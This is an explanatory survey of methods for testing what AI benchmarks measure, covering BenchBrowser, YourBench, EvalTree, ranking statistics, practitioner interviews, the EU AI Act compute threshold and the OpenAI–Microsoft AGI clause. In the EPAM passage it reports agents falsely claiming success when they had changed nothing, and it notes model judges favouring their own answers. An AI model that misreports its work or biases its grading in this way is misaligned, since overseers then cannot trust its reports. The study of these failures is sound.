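If the strengths are 6, 3 and 1, this is 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. The software starts from the observed rankings and finds the strengths that make them most probable. An item that only A and C attempted is still evidence about those two.

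On four existing collections of benchmarks, this method produced rankings close to those based on average scores. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. The rankings also held up when the researchers removed 95% of the data, so the method suits a pool with a lot of missing data. Agreement with average scores is a modest achievement, though, because Ghosh and colleagues consider averaging a poor method. They used it as the standard because no better one exists for real data.

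Converting scores to rankings also discards the size of each difference, so a narrow win on one item counts as much as a large win on another. The Plackett–Luce model can rank A above B on each of two separate sets of items but below B when the sets are merged. This is a known oddity, but the researchers found that it wasn't a problem in practice.

Expert annotators checked the retrieved items for 40 concepts in the language version and 50 in the image version. Mean average precision, which is higher when matching items appear nearer the top of the list, was 0.85 for language and 0.73 for images. The concepts included neuroscience, the Coriolis effect and the iPad. Topics like these are easier to search for than "careful reasoning", because an item about neuroscience usually contains words about the brain, while few items mention the kind of reasoning they require.

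Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether a search changes the ranking of models. They compared the overall ranking with rankings based on items for one concept, and with rankings based on the same number of random items:

| Items retrieved | Agreement with overall ranking, random items (tau) | Agreement with overall ranking, items for one concept (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
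| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

They conclude that models specialise in different subjects. That may be true, but items about one subject often come from the same benchmark and share a format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format affected rankings more than a shared concept did. A fairer baseline would be random items from the same benchmarks, in the same proportions as the retrieved items.

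### How BenchBrowser searches

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, present a newer tool with a somewhat different purpose. They want practitioners to be able to read the items behind a capability claim and judge for themselves whether a benchmark tests what they care about. The main pool has about 70,000 items from roughly 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K, the exam questions of MMLU, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A search takes about five seconds and has three stages:

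1. A language model rewrites the user's query into a form that is easier to match.
2. An embedding search finds the items closest to the rewritten query.
3. A language model removes items that are obviously off topic.

The first stage is necessary because a description of a capability doesn't look much like a test question. Diddee and colleagues tried several ways to rewrite queries. For "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia", one method produced narrower topics, such as territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Another converted the query and the whole pool into short tags, such as "geopolitical_analysis" and "southeast_asia". A third generated three test questions in different formats, including a multiple-choice question about the main cause of those disputes, and searched for items that resembled them.

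They graded the top 20 items for three types of query. Topics were subjects such as law, skills were broad abilities such as critical thinking, and applications were specific tasks such as studying for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Precision here is the share of retrieved items that a language model judged relevant or partially relevant:

| Search method | Topics | Skills | Applications |
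|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Keyword search | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Embedding search with the user's own words | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Embedding search with made-up questions | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Made-up questions worked best for topics and skills, so Diddee and colleagues used them in the finished tool. These questions didn't help with applications, where the search did worst. Applications tend to combine several requirements, and the pool may contain few items that meet all of them.

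The standard for relevance was generous, since even random items scored about 0.3 for topics and skills. The same small model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the questions, filtered the results and graded the remaining items, so if it misinterpreted a query, it could have approved items that fit the misinterpretation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite graded the items instead, it was stricter, but its precision scores had a correlation of 0.80 with GPT-5 mini's. That makes an error specific to one model less likely, but both models could still have misinterpreted a query in the same way.

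The questions GPT-5 mini makes up also affect whose definition the search uses. Someone who types "reasoning" gets items similar to three questions that the model generates as typical examples of reasoning. A teacher who cares about valid steps and an engineer who cares about right answers would get much the same list unless they wrote their definitions into the query.

### What ten practitioners thought of the results

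Diddee and colleagues had ten people with experience in language technology grade the top 20 items for each of 71 queries. Three people graded each item, giving 4,260 judgements. A relevant item scored 1, a partially relevant one 0.5 and an irrelevant one 0. Fleiss's kappa measures how much the graders agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Type of query | Average from people | Average from the language model | Agreement between people (kappa) |
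|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Skills | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Applications | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Queries written to match an existing benchmark | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Queries suggested by practitioners | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The average precision figures for topics, skills and applications probably overstate how well a typical search works, because people checked only the ten queries of each type that had the highest precision according to the language model. This was a sensible way to find out whether the model's high grades were deserved. The queries suggested by practitioners, such as making charts with the Python library Matplotlib, are a fairer test because nobody chose them for their scores. Their average precision of 0.70 suggests that the tool is useful, as long as the user reads the items and discards some of them.

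The language model was far more lenient than people on queries written to match an existing benchmark. Six queries caused most of the gap. One came from a task that requires finding the hidden idea connecting several very different things. The researchers had shortened this to "identifying the underlying concept for a given set of items", which left out the specific ability the benchmark's makers had in mind. One annotator objected that almost anything in a subject could share an underlying concept.

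Agreement between people was low for every type of query. Diddee and colleagues note that most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", so people usually agreed that an item was at least roughly on topic. Kappa can also be low when nearly every item gets the same grade. If two people each marked 95% of items relevant at random, they would agree about 90% of the time, but kappa would be zero. This could explain the low kappa for topics, where almost everything was relevant, but it explains the result for the practitioners' own queries less well, because the average there was only 0.70.

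Some of the disagreement between annotators was about what the capability includes. For the query "Learn Differential Equations", the tool retrieved a question in Spanish asking for the antiderivative of a function. One annotator marked it relevant because solving differential equations requires finding antiderivatives. Another marked it irrelevant because it tested translation and a different part of mathematics. Both views are reasonable, and a better search algorithm could not resolve the disagreement. The tool should therefore let each user accept or reject items instead of treating the average grade as correct.

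### What the Python and Go figures measure

Diddee and colleagues next looked for gaps in coverage, which would be a problem of content validity. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to list 20 broad capabilities and several variants of each, then searched for every variant. For "write a function in…", they varied the programming language:

| Language | Share of retrieved items judged relevant |
|---|---|
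| Python | 0.867 |
| C++ | 0.741 |
| Rust | 0.478 |
| JavaScript | 0.346 |
| Java | 0.286 |
| Go | 0.100 |

Each figure is the share of items retrieved for one query that a language model judged fully relevant, not counting partially relevant ones. For example, 26 fully relevant items in a list of 30 would give 0.867, and three in 30 would give 0.100. The figures don't mean that 87% of the coding items in the pool are in Python, or that models write better Python than Go.

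The share of relevant items in a short list is also a poor guide to how many the pool holds. A list of 30 could score 0.867 whether the pool held 26 good Python items or 2,600. Go's low score is more informative because, unless the search itself failed, finding few relevant items among the best matches probably means that few others exist. In the middle of the table, Rust oddly ranks ahead of both JavaScript and Java. Perhaps the language model sometimes accepted a problem written for another language because the underlying algorithm was the same. That would be reasonable if coding means designing algorithms, but wrong if it means knowing a particular language.

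Other capabilities had similar gaps. The share was 0.867 for debugging syntax errors but 0.269 for memory leaks, and 0.759 for writing a fantasy story but 0.517 for historical fiction. Diddee and colleagues found the same overall trend when they repeated the searches with a keyword method, so the embedding search probably didn't create the gaps. They acknowledge that a language model chose the variants and judged the items without human checks, and they treat the results as a preliminary signal.

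The gaps also depend on which benchmarks are in the pool. HumanEval is the only dedicated coding benchmark listed, and its problems are in Python. Newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench Multilingual cover more languages but aren't on the list. The Go result is therefore good evidence that this pool is short of Go problems, but only weak evidence of a shortage across benchmarks in general. The warning is still useful to a company that writes Go, because it could learn almost nothing about its own work from an average "coding" score on these benchmarks.

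### Testing whether rankings agree

A practitioner might also want to know whether the retrieved items rank models the same way as a benchmark designed for the purpose, a property called convergent validity. Diddee and colleagues used queries that matched an existing benchmark, which they call the gold set, and tested eight models on both it and the retrieved items. They included only queries whose retrieved items people had judged at least partially relevant on average.

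Small sets of items give unstable rankings, so some disagreement is inevitable. To allow for this, the researchers calculated

Δ = τ_gold − τ_retrieved

Here τ_retrieved is Kendall's tau between the ranking on the retrieved items and the ranking on an equally large random sample of the gold set. The baseline, τ_gold, is the tau between the ranking on a random sample of the gold set and the ranking on the whole gold set. Both are averages over 50 random draws. A large Δ is supposed to show that the retrieved items rank models differently for reasons other than the small number of items.

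But Δ would usually be above zero even if the retrieved items measured the same thing as the gold items. The baseline compares one small, noisy sample with the full set that contains it, while τ_retrieved compares two small, noisy samples. Suppose the full gold set always puts two models in the right order and a small sample does so 90% of the time. The tau between the sample and the full set is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Two independent samples agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so the tau between them is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Δ would therefore be 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16 even if the retrieved items were another random sample of the same benchmark.

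In a better comparison, reported in the paper's appendix, Diddee and colleagues drew two random samples of the same size from each gold set and calculated the tau between them. For most queries, this tau was fairly close to τ_gold, so the bias in Δ was usually small. The tau for the retrieved items was often much lower, and sometimes near zero or negative. The choice of baseline therefore can't explain the large differences, though a small positive Δ means little. This check may still be slightly too favourable to the gold set, because two samples from a small benchmark can contain some of the same items.

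The check wouldn't detect two other possible causes. The appendix describes choosing, separately for each model, the query wording that led to the items on which that model scored highest. If the researchers did this, different models may have answered different questions, which could change their order. The scores also mix different measures. On some items a model gets 1 for a correct answer, while on others it gets 1 only if its answer beats one written by a particular small model. ONEBench's method of ranking the models on each item was designed to avoid averaging such scores.

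### Why the rankings reversed

Diddee and colleagues read the items to find out why some rankings changed so much, and identified three causes:

- The format or scoring changed. For a query about the Hindu religion, the gold set had multiple-choice questions such as which gods are associated with a flying elephant. The search also found items from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, including one about how to learn about ancient Hinduism. Some of the best models on the gold set were nearly the worst on such items.
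- The items tested different versions of the capability. For "solving puzzles", the gold set included counting coloured objects on a desk, while the search found a request for help from someone attempting their first crossword.
- The items moved from a bare exercise to a realistic situation. One programming item asked for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. Another described a job interview in which someone had already worked out an algorithm for the interviewer's question.

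These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading examples, and an experiment would be more convincing. For instance, researchers could rewrite the questions about Hinduism in both formats and see whether the rankings then agreed.

In the Hinduism case, the search matched the subject of the item but not the skill. A model could complete the passage about learning Hinduism without knowing anything about the religion, and HellaSwag was never offered as a test of religious knowledge, so this also isn't really a disagreement between two tests of the same capability. The puzzle case is closer to the disputes over reasoning, since both items arguably involve puzzles and people could disagree about which kind matters. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, that disagreement is conceptual, and the user has to settle it.

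### What an old pool can't provide

The ranking test used eight small models, with about 4 to 14 billion parameters, including several from 2024 or earlier. Eight models make 28 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by about 0.07, and a few reversals can easily happen by chance when models are close in ability. The test shows that retrieved items can produce a very different ranking from a dedicated benchmark, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with the leading models of late 2026.

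Much of BenchBrowser's pool consists of benchmarks that earlier models had nearly mastered, such as GSM8K, so the items it retrieves may not distinguish between the models on a buyer's shortlist. Reading the items still shows what a familiar benchmark covers, and for now BenchBrowser is better suited to that than to ranking models.

Search also can't find items that nobody has written. Adding newer benchmarks would help with Go, but no public benchmark tests whether a model understands one insurer's claims rules. In such cases someone has to write new items.

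### Writing new items from a user's documents

*YourBench* (2025) describes a free tool that writes test questions from documents supplied by the user, such as manuals or policies. The software divides each document into sections, and several language models write questions and answers for each section, quoting the passage that supports each answer. A program then checks that each quotation closely matches the document and removes near-duplicate questions.

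Twenty annotators checked about 2,000 of the questions and judged about 85% valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the document. With about 15 faulty questions in every 100, a user comparing two models whose scores differ by a few points would need to check the questions first. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a higher share of valid questions, 96%, but its questions covered a narrower range and were often routine.

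When several language models write nearly the same question, the tool keeps one copy and gives it more weight. This is sensible if the repeated questions cover the most important facts, but they might just cover facts that are easy to turn into questions. An insurer may care most about a rare exception that only one model asked about, and that question would get less weight.

*YourBench* tested its method by recreating seven MMLU subjects from Wikipedia pages, at a cost of less than $2 per subject. The new questions ranked eight language models in the same order as the original ones when each model's scores were averaged across the subjects. But across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation between new and old scores was only 0.30.

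Someone choosing a model for anatomy needs a reliable ranking on anatomy, which the perfect result for averages doesn't guarantee. The 0.30 correlation doesn't rule one out, because it combines all the subjects. If the new anatomy questions were much harder than the old ones and the new astronomy questions only slightly harder, the correlation could be low even though the models kept the same order within each subject. A separate correlation for each subject would be more useful to a practitioner.

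Users who have no suitable documents can let a language model propose the whole test. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then write 8,529 problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than o3-mini at linear algebra and differential equations but slightly worse at geometry and probability, differences that an overall score would hide.

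To save money, Afkanpour and colleagues' method can test a model on some capabilities and predict its scores on others with similar descriptions. This assumes that the scores will also be similar, which would be false for a model that could write functions in Python but not in Go. A single model, o4-mini, proposed the capabilities, wrote the problems, solved them and checked the solutions, so the same mistake could affect every stage. The researchers inspected a selection by hand and found strong agreement with the automatic checks. But even a perfect set of problems would be based on o4-mini's definition of mathematics. That is convenient for someone without a definition, but people who already have one would need to edit the list of capabilities.

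### Sorting the items into capabilities

People who don't know what to search for may prefer to see what a benchmark contains. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of capabilities. A language model first describes the skill each item requires. The software groups items with similar descriptions, then divides each group into smaller ones until every branch ends in a single item. Finally, a language model writes a description for each group.

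The tree shows where a model is weak. On MATH, the set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes. The software looks for groups in which accuracy is significantly below a level the user chooses, and tries to report the most specific group that explains the weakness. If a model fails at abstract algebra but does well at basic arithmetic, the report should name abstract algebra instead of algebra as a whole.

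A user who checks many groups will find some that look weak by chance. If 100 groups had accuracy exactly at the chosen level, a test at the usual 5% level would wrongly flag about five. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this and suggest allowing for it when choosing the level. They do have evidence that the weaknesses are real, because models also tended to do badly on new items from the same groups. Training a model on problems aimed at its weaknesses also improved its MATH score 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics problems.

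In data from Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena), the tree also showed two weaker models ranking well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on a group of items described as ethical and inclusive communication. Many of those items were toxic requests, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. Zeng and colleagues call this a flaw in the evaluation. It is a flaw if the ranking is meant to reflect developers' values, but the votes may have accurately recorded what those users wanted.

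Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, group items from different benchmarks by the information provided, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of the answer. In one case at Baidu, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% after further training. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had stopped teaching it when to end. When the researchers corrected this without changing the training data, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the extra training. Sorting items only by subject or skill could easily have made the drop look like a loss of reasoning ability.

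Whoever defines the categories also decides what a search or a report can show. Sahu, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Belongs in the Eval Set?*, describe a system at Microsoft that sorts customers' test queries into about 30 capabilities defined by Microsoft. It keeps a small set that covers as many combinations of capabilities as possible, so that engineers can check each new release of a product. The system uses customers' queries because generated ones would include combinations that no customer would build and would miss how real people phrase things. These are strong reasons not to rely entirely on generated tests. But customers supply only the queries, so if a customer cares about a distinction missing from Microsoft's list, the system may treat the query that tests it as a duplicate and discard it. Reviewers can add categories when many queries don't fit.

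### Testing the whole application

All these methods test a model mostly by its answers to separate items, but a company usually buys a model to run inside a larger system. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software services company EPAM, tests models inside small but complete versions of real applications. These include a tool that moves databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, a free alternative, and a chatbot that answers questions from documentation.

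The team that adds an application has to supply its data, a scoring method and a list of what it measures. That list defines the capabilities. One capability for the company's support-request agent is "action honesty", which the team measures partly by how often the agent claims success when it hasn't changed anything. Agents claimed success in 0% to 55% of the runs where they had changed nothing, depending on the setup.

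Grynets and colleagues also grade the evidence for each result. The weakest evidence is the system's own report that it succeeded. Stronger evidence comes from checking the output for errors, then from running it, and then from comparing it with a reference answer. The strongest comes from comparing its behaviour with the original system's. For the database work, they compared 216 pieces of converted code with a real Oracle database and found that 108 were demonstrably correct, meaning that the tests found no contradiction or that the new code failed exactly where the original did. The code could still behave differently on inputs they didn't test.

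Testing the whole application can also reveal effects that don't carry over to other systems. One change to the instructions improved the sorting of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, made it 3.4 points worse in another and had no effect in a third. The method therefore compares only results that share the same data, scoring method and fixed settings. Anything unmeasured stays blank in a model's profile, because a zero or an average would look like a result.

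This approach stays closest to the user's own definition, but it takes the most work. Each application needs its own data and scoring, and if either changes, new results can't be compared with old ones. The findings so far are preliminary. Some come from small samples or single runs, and EPAM's engineers designed both the applications and the tests. A company with fewer resources could start with a few dozen past cases whose correct outcomes it knows, and check what the system did in each one instead of relying on the system's own report of success.

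## Who should decide what a capability means

A company that tests a model on its own past cases decides for itself what the model should be able to do. That is fine for a private purchase. But suppliers also advertise "reasoning" scores to the public, and governments write laws about highly capable models. In those cases, people have to rely on a definition that somebody else chose.

### The case for user choice

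People need models for different purposes. If a maths tutor wants valid steps and an engineer only wants right answers, their dispute is conceptual, in Wallach and colleagues' terms, so more testing won't show that the tutor or the engineer is wrong.

Users also tend to know which mistakes matter in their own work. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a practitioner who worked on a medical speech system said in an interview that "one word wrong can negate the rest of the entire clinical report". A general summarising test could easily treat that word as a small slip in a good summary.

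A fixed definition can also hide value judgements. Jo and Wilson give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. If one patient in 100 has the disease, an algorithm that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but useless. Recall, the share of sick patients the algorithm finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, are more informative. Improving one often makes the other worse, so someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more sick patient. A benchmark maker who combines the two measures into a single score makes that decision for the hospital.

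The best objection to letting users choose the definition is that a bad choice often hurts someone else. If a hospital picks a bad test, for example, its patients get the missed diagnoses. Messick's argument that validity includes the consequences of using a test applies to buyers as much as to test makers. User choice also makes claims harder to check, because a company can answer any bad result by saying it meant something else by "reasoning".

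### What a common test can do

A shared test can produce results that its participants don't want. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 benchmark for turning speech into text, run by the US military's research agency. The most advanced AI systems of the time did no better than statistical methods that people called "dumb". The builders of the advanced systems would probably not have chosen that test themselves.

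The magazine was introducing an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts most criticisms of them, including that they encourage gaming and often fail to predict real-world results, but thinks they have driven the field's progress. His explanation, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is that model rankings carry over to new datasets much better than scores do. For example, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data that was as different as possible from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

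A benchmark is more reliable for a developer choosing between two designs than for a regulator who wants to know whether a model exceeds a fixed level. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* similarly argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks have long disagreed because they want different things from the number, and that both are right. This is awkward for supporters of common standards, because holding a company to account often requires a fixed level. A law that applied to every model scoring above 80% on some test would depend on the absolute score, which is the part of the result that carries over worst.

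Hardt also doubts that rankings are as stable for language models as they were for image classifiers. One reason is that developers prepare their models differently, which he would correct by giving every model the same training before the test. Another is that language models do many tasks, and someone has to combine the results. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A beats Model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A is ahead, with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models, C and D, join:

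| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2.00 |
| B | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2.67 |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 3.67 |

Now B is ahead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt compares this to voting theory, where no method of combining rankings is perfect, and says that more varied tasks make a leaderboard more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to weight the tasks. So the best objection to a common standard is that its makers also have to choose what counts, and others may mistake that choice for a neutral fact.

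Handing the judgement to an AI model doesn't remove the need for people either. Hardt notes that models acting as judges favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for this with a small set of answers that people have marked. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, he says, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

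### Picking the definition after seeing the scores

The main danger of free choice is that a seller can pick the definition after seeing the scores. In the earlier example of Python and Go, the company selling Model A could define coding as 80% Python and its rival could define it as half Python and half Go, so both could truthfully advertise the better coding model.

By choosing the most favourable definition, a seller can show a lead even when two models are equally good. Suppose that under any one definition, chance produces a gap between their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. A seller that tries ten definitions and reports the most favourable can expect a lead of about 3 points, or about 3.7 points with twenty definitions. This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, definitions often share test items, which would make the lead smaller.

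This is hard to detect because readers see only the definition the seller kept. The reports for the three leading models of October 2026 had only two of nine coding benchmarks in common. There may be good reasons for that, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies chose their benchmarks before or after running them.

Critics can also change a definition to suit the result. For example, someone might say that a model can't reason until it proves a new theorem, and then, after it proves one, say that real reasoning means solving puzzles without tools.

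### Committing in advance

The obvious remedy is to settle the definition before anyone sees the scores. An evaluator would publish the test items or the method for choosing them, the scoring rule and weights, and the result that would change the decision. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial before it starts.

Committing to a definition in advance only works if the seller doesn't already know the scores. A seller can run a public benchmark privately, then commit to whichever definition favours its model. Secret questions, like those in NIST's testing programme, make this harder.

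People often find out what they want by looking at a model's output. One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants said, "I don't know what good looks like" before release. It would be unreasonable to hold that person to a definition written before they knew what they wanted. A team can instead use one set of outputs to work out its definition, write the definition down, and then score a fresh set. Cronbach and Meehl had a similar rule for revised theories.

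Evaluators can also report results under several definitions. The choice of definition matters only where it changes the ranking. A third model that scored 92% in Python and 75% in Go, for example, would beat both A and B at any mix of the two languages. But a seller could still pick five nearly identical definitions, so it would help to let a customer or a competitor nominate one.

The Evaluation Card that Jo and Wilson propose has four parts:

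1. The meaning of capability: what a higher score means. It could be average performance, estimated ability or mastery of particular skills. It could also take into account how much computation a model spends on each answer.
2. The structure of the tasks: whether they draw on separate skills that a single score would hide.
3. Sources of variation: which conditions the evaluators averaged over and which they held fixed. In their own experiment, Jo and Wilson varied the wording of the questions but kept the models' settings the same and left out the effect of long conversations.
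4. Robustness checks: whether the conclusions survive under other plausible theories of capability, and what might explain any differences.

The card would make it much easier to see what a score depends on. But it doesn't record when the evaluators made their choices, so a seller could pick the most flattering definition and then fill in the card honestly. Adding the date of each choice and the definitions the evaluators tried and dropped would partly fix this.

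Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks are quick engineering aids that don't need a theory behind them. They reply that stating assumptions needn't slow anyone down and prevents misunderstandings when other people reuse the results. This is persuasive for scores that a company publishes, but a team comparing ten versions of a prompt in an afternoon has little reason to write a card for each.

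### How practitioners define quality

The case for user choice assumes that users can define what they want. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built with language models, for 45 to 60 minutes each, between February and May 2025. Six were researchers, four designers, four software engineers and three data scientists, and two worked in marketing. Their employers ranged from teams of fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, and their products included legal search tools and voice assistants for cars. They mostly used models that other companies had trained.

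Twelve of them began with "vibe checks", trying the product to see how it felt. Some then turned their reactions into criteria. One person working on an educational platform kept a list of what made outputs good or bad and used it to grade new ones. Another, building a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet.

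Fourteen participants described narrowing vague words. "Engaging" became "storyline quality and interaction effectiveness", and "useful" became "saves money or improves quality". This is a reasonable start on what Wallach and colleagues call systematisation, but "storyline quality" would need to be narrowed at least once more before two people could mark it the same way.

None of the participants reported running large benchmark suites such as MMLU to evaluate their products, and one called them "bordering on useless", though several used public leaderboards to decide which models to try. The interviews also revealed five common difficulties:

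| Difficulty | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on what the evaluation is for | 10 |
| Defining what to measure and what counts as good | 13 |
| Choosing a method | 13 |
| Technical problems and lack of staff | 10 |
| Turning results into improvements | 17 |

A participant who worked on case management software found that colleagues were "talking about completely different things". They settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer is supported by the customer's documents, because they objected to it least. The participant then asked what they would do if the product scored 0.5, and whether they would withdraw it if the scores were bad. Nobody would answer, and the participant said, "Potentially we just ignore it if we don't like it."

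Even a team that wants to act may not know how. One tester found a training chatbot patronising, which its makers hadn't noticed. They believed her, but they couldn't tell from her reaction whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies.

These interviews partly support letting users choose, because the participants could name qualities that mattered to their products and that public benchmarks missed. But "the user" was often a group whose members disagreed and sometimes settled for a compromise that nobody particularly wanted. Such a group could use BenchBrowser to find test items for groundedness, but not to determine whether groundedness was the right thing to measure.

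People who are given the choice therefore also need someone to lead the discussion and a decision rule they agree on early. If the case management team had written "we won't launch below 0.7" before testing, they would have found a score of 0.5 harder to ignore. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation alongside the product, keeping records of what worked, and changing one thing at a time so the team can see what caused an improvement.

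The sample was small. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, so the sample may overrepresent people already interested in evaluation. People without that interest might find the choice even harder.

### Letting clinical practice decide

In medicine, researchers can narrow the argument over definitions by testing benchmarks against real clinical data, as Alaa and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Many medical benchmarks consist of licensing exam questions, and researchers use them to support broad claims, such as that a model reasons like a doctor. In a small demonstration, Alaa and colleagues compared popular benchmarks with clinical data and found significant gaps in the benchmarks' validity.

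A hospital that wants a model to spot urgent cases can check the model's scores against the known outcomes of past patients, much as an insurer can check them against past claims. This is better than asking each hospital to choose the benchmark that looks most like medicine.

Clinical practice can't fully determine what a capability means, because someone still has to choose which outcome matters. Catching urgent cases, saving doctors' time and explaining a diagnosis clearly are different goals, and a benchmark could predict success at one but not the others. Medical records also show what doctors did, which isn't always what they should have done. Many clinics have too few patients or too little expertise to study whether a benchmark predicts the outcome they chose, so it would make sense for hospitals with similar needs to share a study. They would then have a common standard that is based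 on evidence and limited to a specific use.

### "High-impact capabilities" in European law

Governments can't leave the definition to each user, because the companies they regulate would choose the most convenient one. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act treats a general-purpose model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk and requires its provider to take on extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

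The Act doesn't specify which benchmarks to use to identify these models. The version published in 2024 uses a simpler measure, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each training token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would take about 1.08 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold, though the two models might be almost equally capable.

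Training compute is a crude measure of capability. Better data or training methods can make a smaller model as good as a larger one, and the measure leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. But a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and can't lower it by picking a different benchmark after seeing the scores.

The Act also provides for cases where the measure is wrong. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, but it can't choose its own definition of them.

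*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce these rules. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028. The guide still describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

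### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI had more trouble with a definition in a private contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a provision under which Microsoft would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply that definition, someone would have to decide which work counts, how to weigh different jobs and how much supervision an autonomous system can have.

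In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test for AGI. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this test was added to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

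Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor sign of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build a very general system and earn little because competitors offered something similar for less. The financial test also still required judgement, because it reportedly concerned the ability to generate the profits, which someone would have had to assess before the money arrived.

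The two companies also had opposite interests in the answer. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it would declare AGI too early because of one high-performing model. This shows the danger of choosing a definition after seeing the scores when billions of dollars depend on it.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel verified one, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. A panel stops one party from deciding alone, but if the experts disagreed about what AGI meant, the choice of experts could have decided the result.

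The companies then made the question much less important. Under their April 2026 agreement, the payments run through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison infers that the clause is no longer in effect. Preferring a date is understandable, because a court can easily verify it and neither company can change it by building a better model.

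### Shared items, separate weights

A middle position is to share the test items and the reporting rules but let users choose their own definitions of a capability. A public body or a group of companies would run each model under stated conditions and publish the result for every item. Users could then weight the items to suit their own work, and anyone who doubted a result could recalculate it.

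This arrangement deals well with disputes about weights, but less well with disputes about what counts as success. If the shared records show only whether each final answer was right, the tutor who cares about valid steps can't identify them by changing the weights. The testers would also have to keep the models' full answers so that other people could mark them differently.

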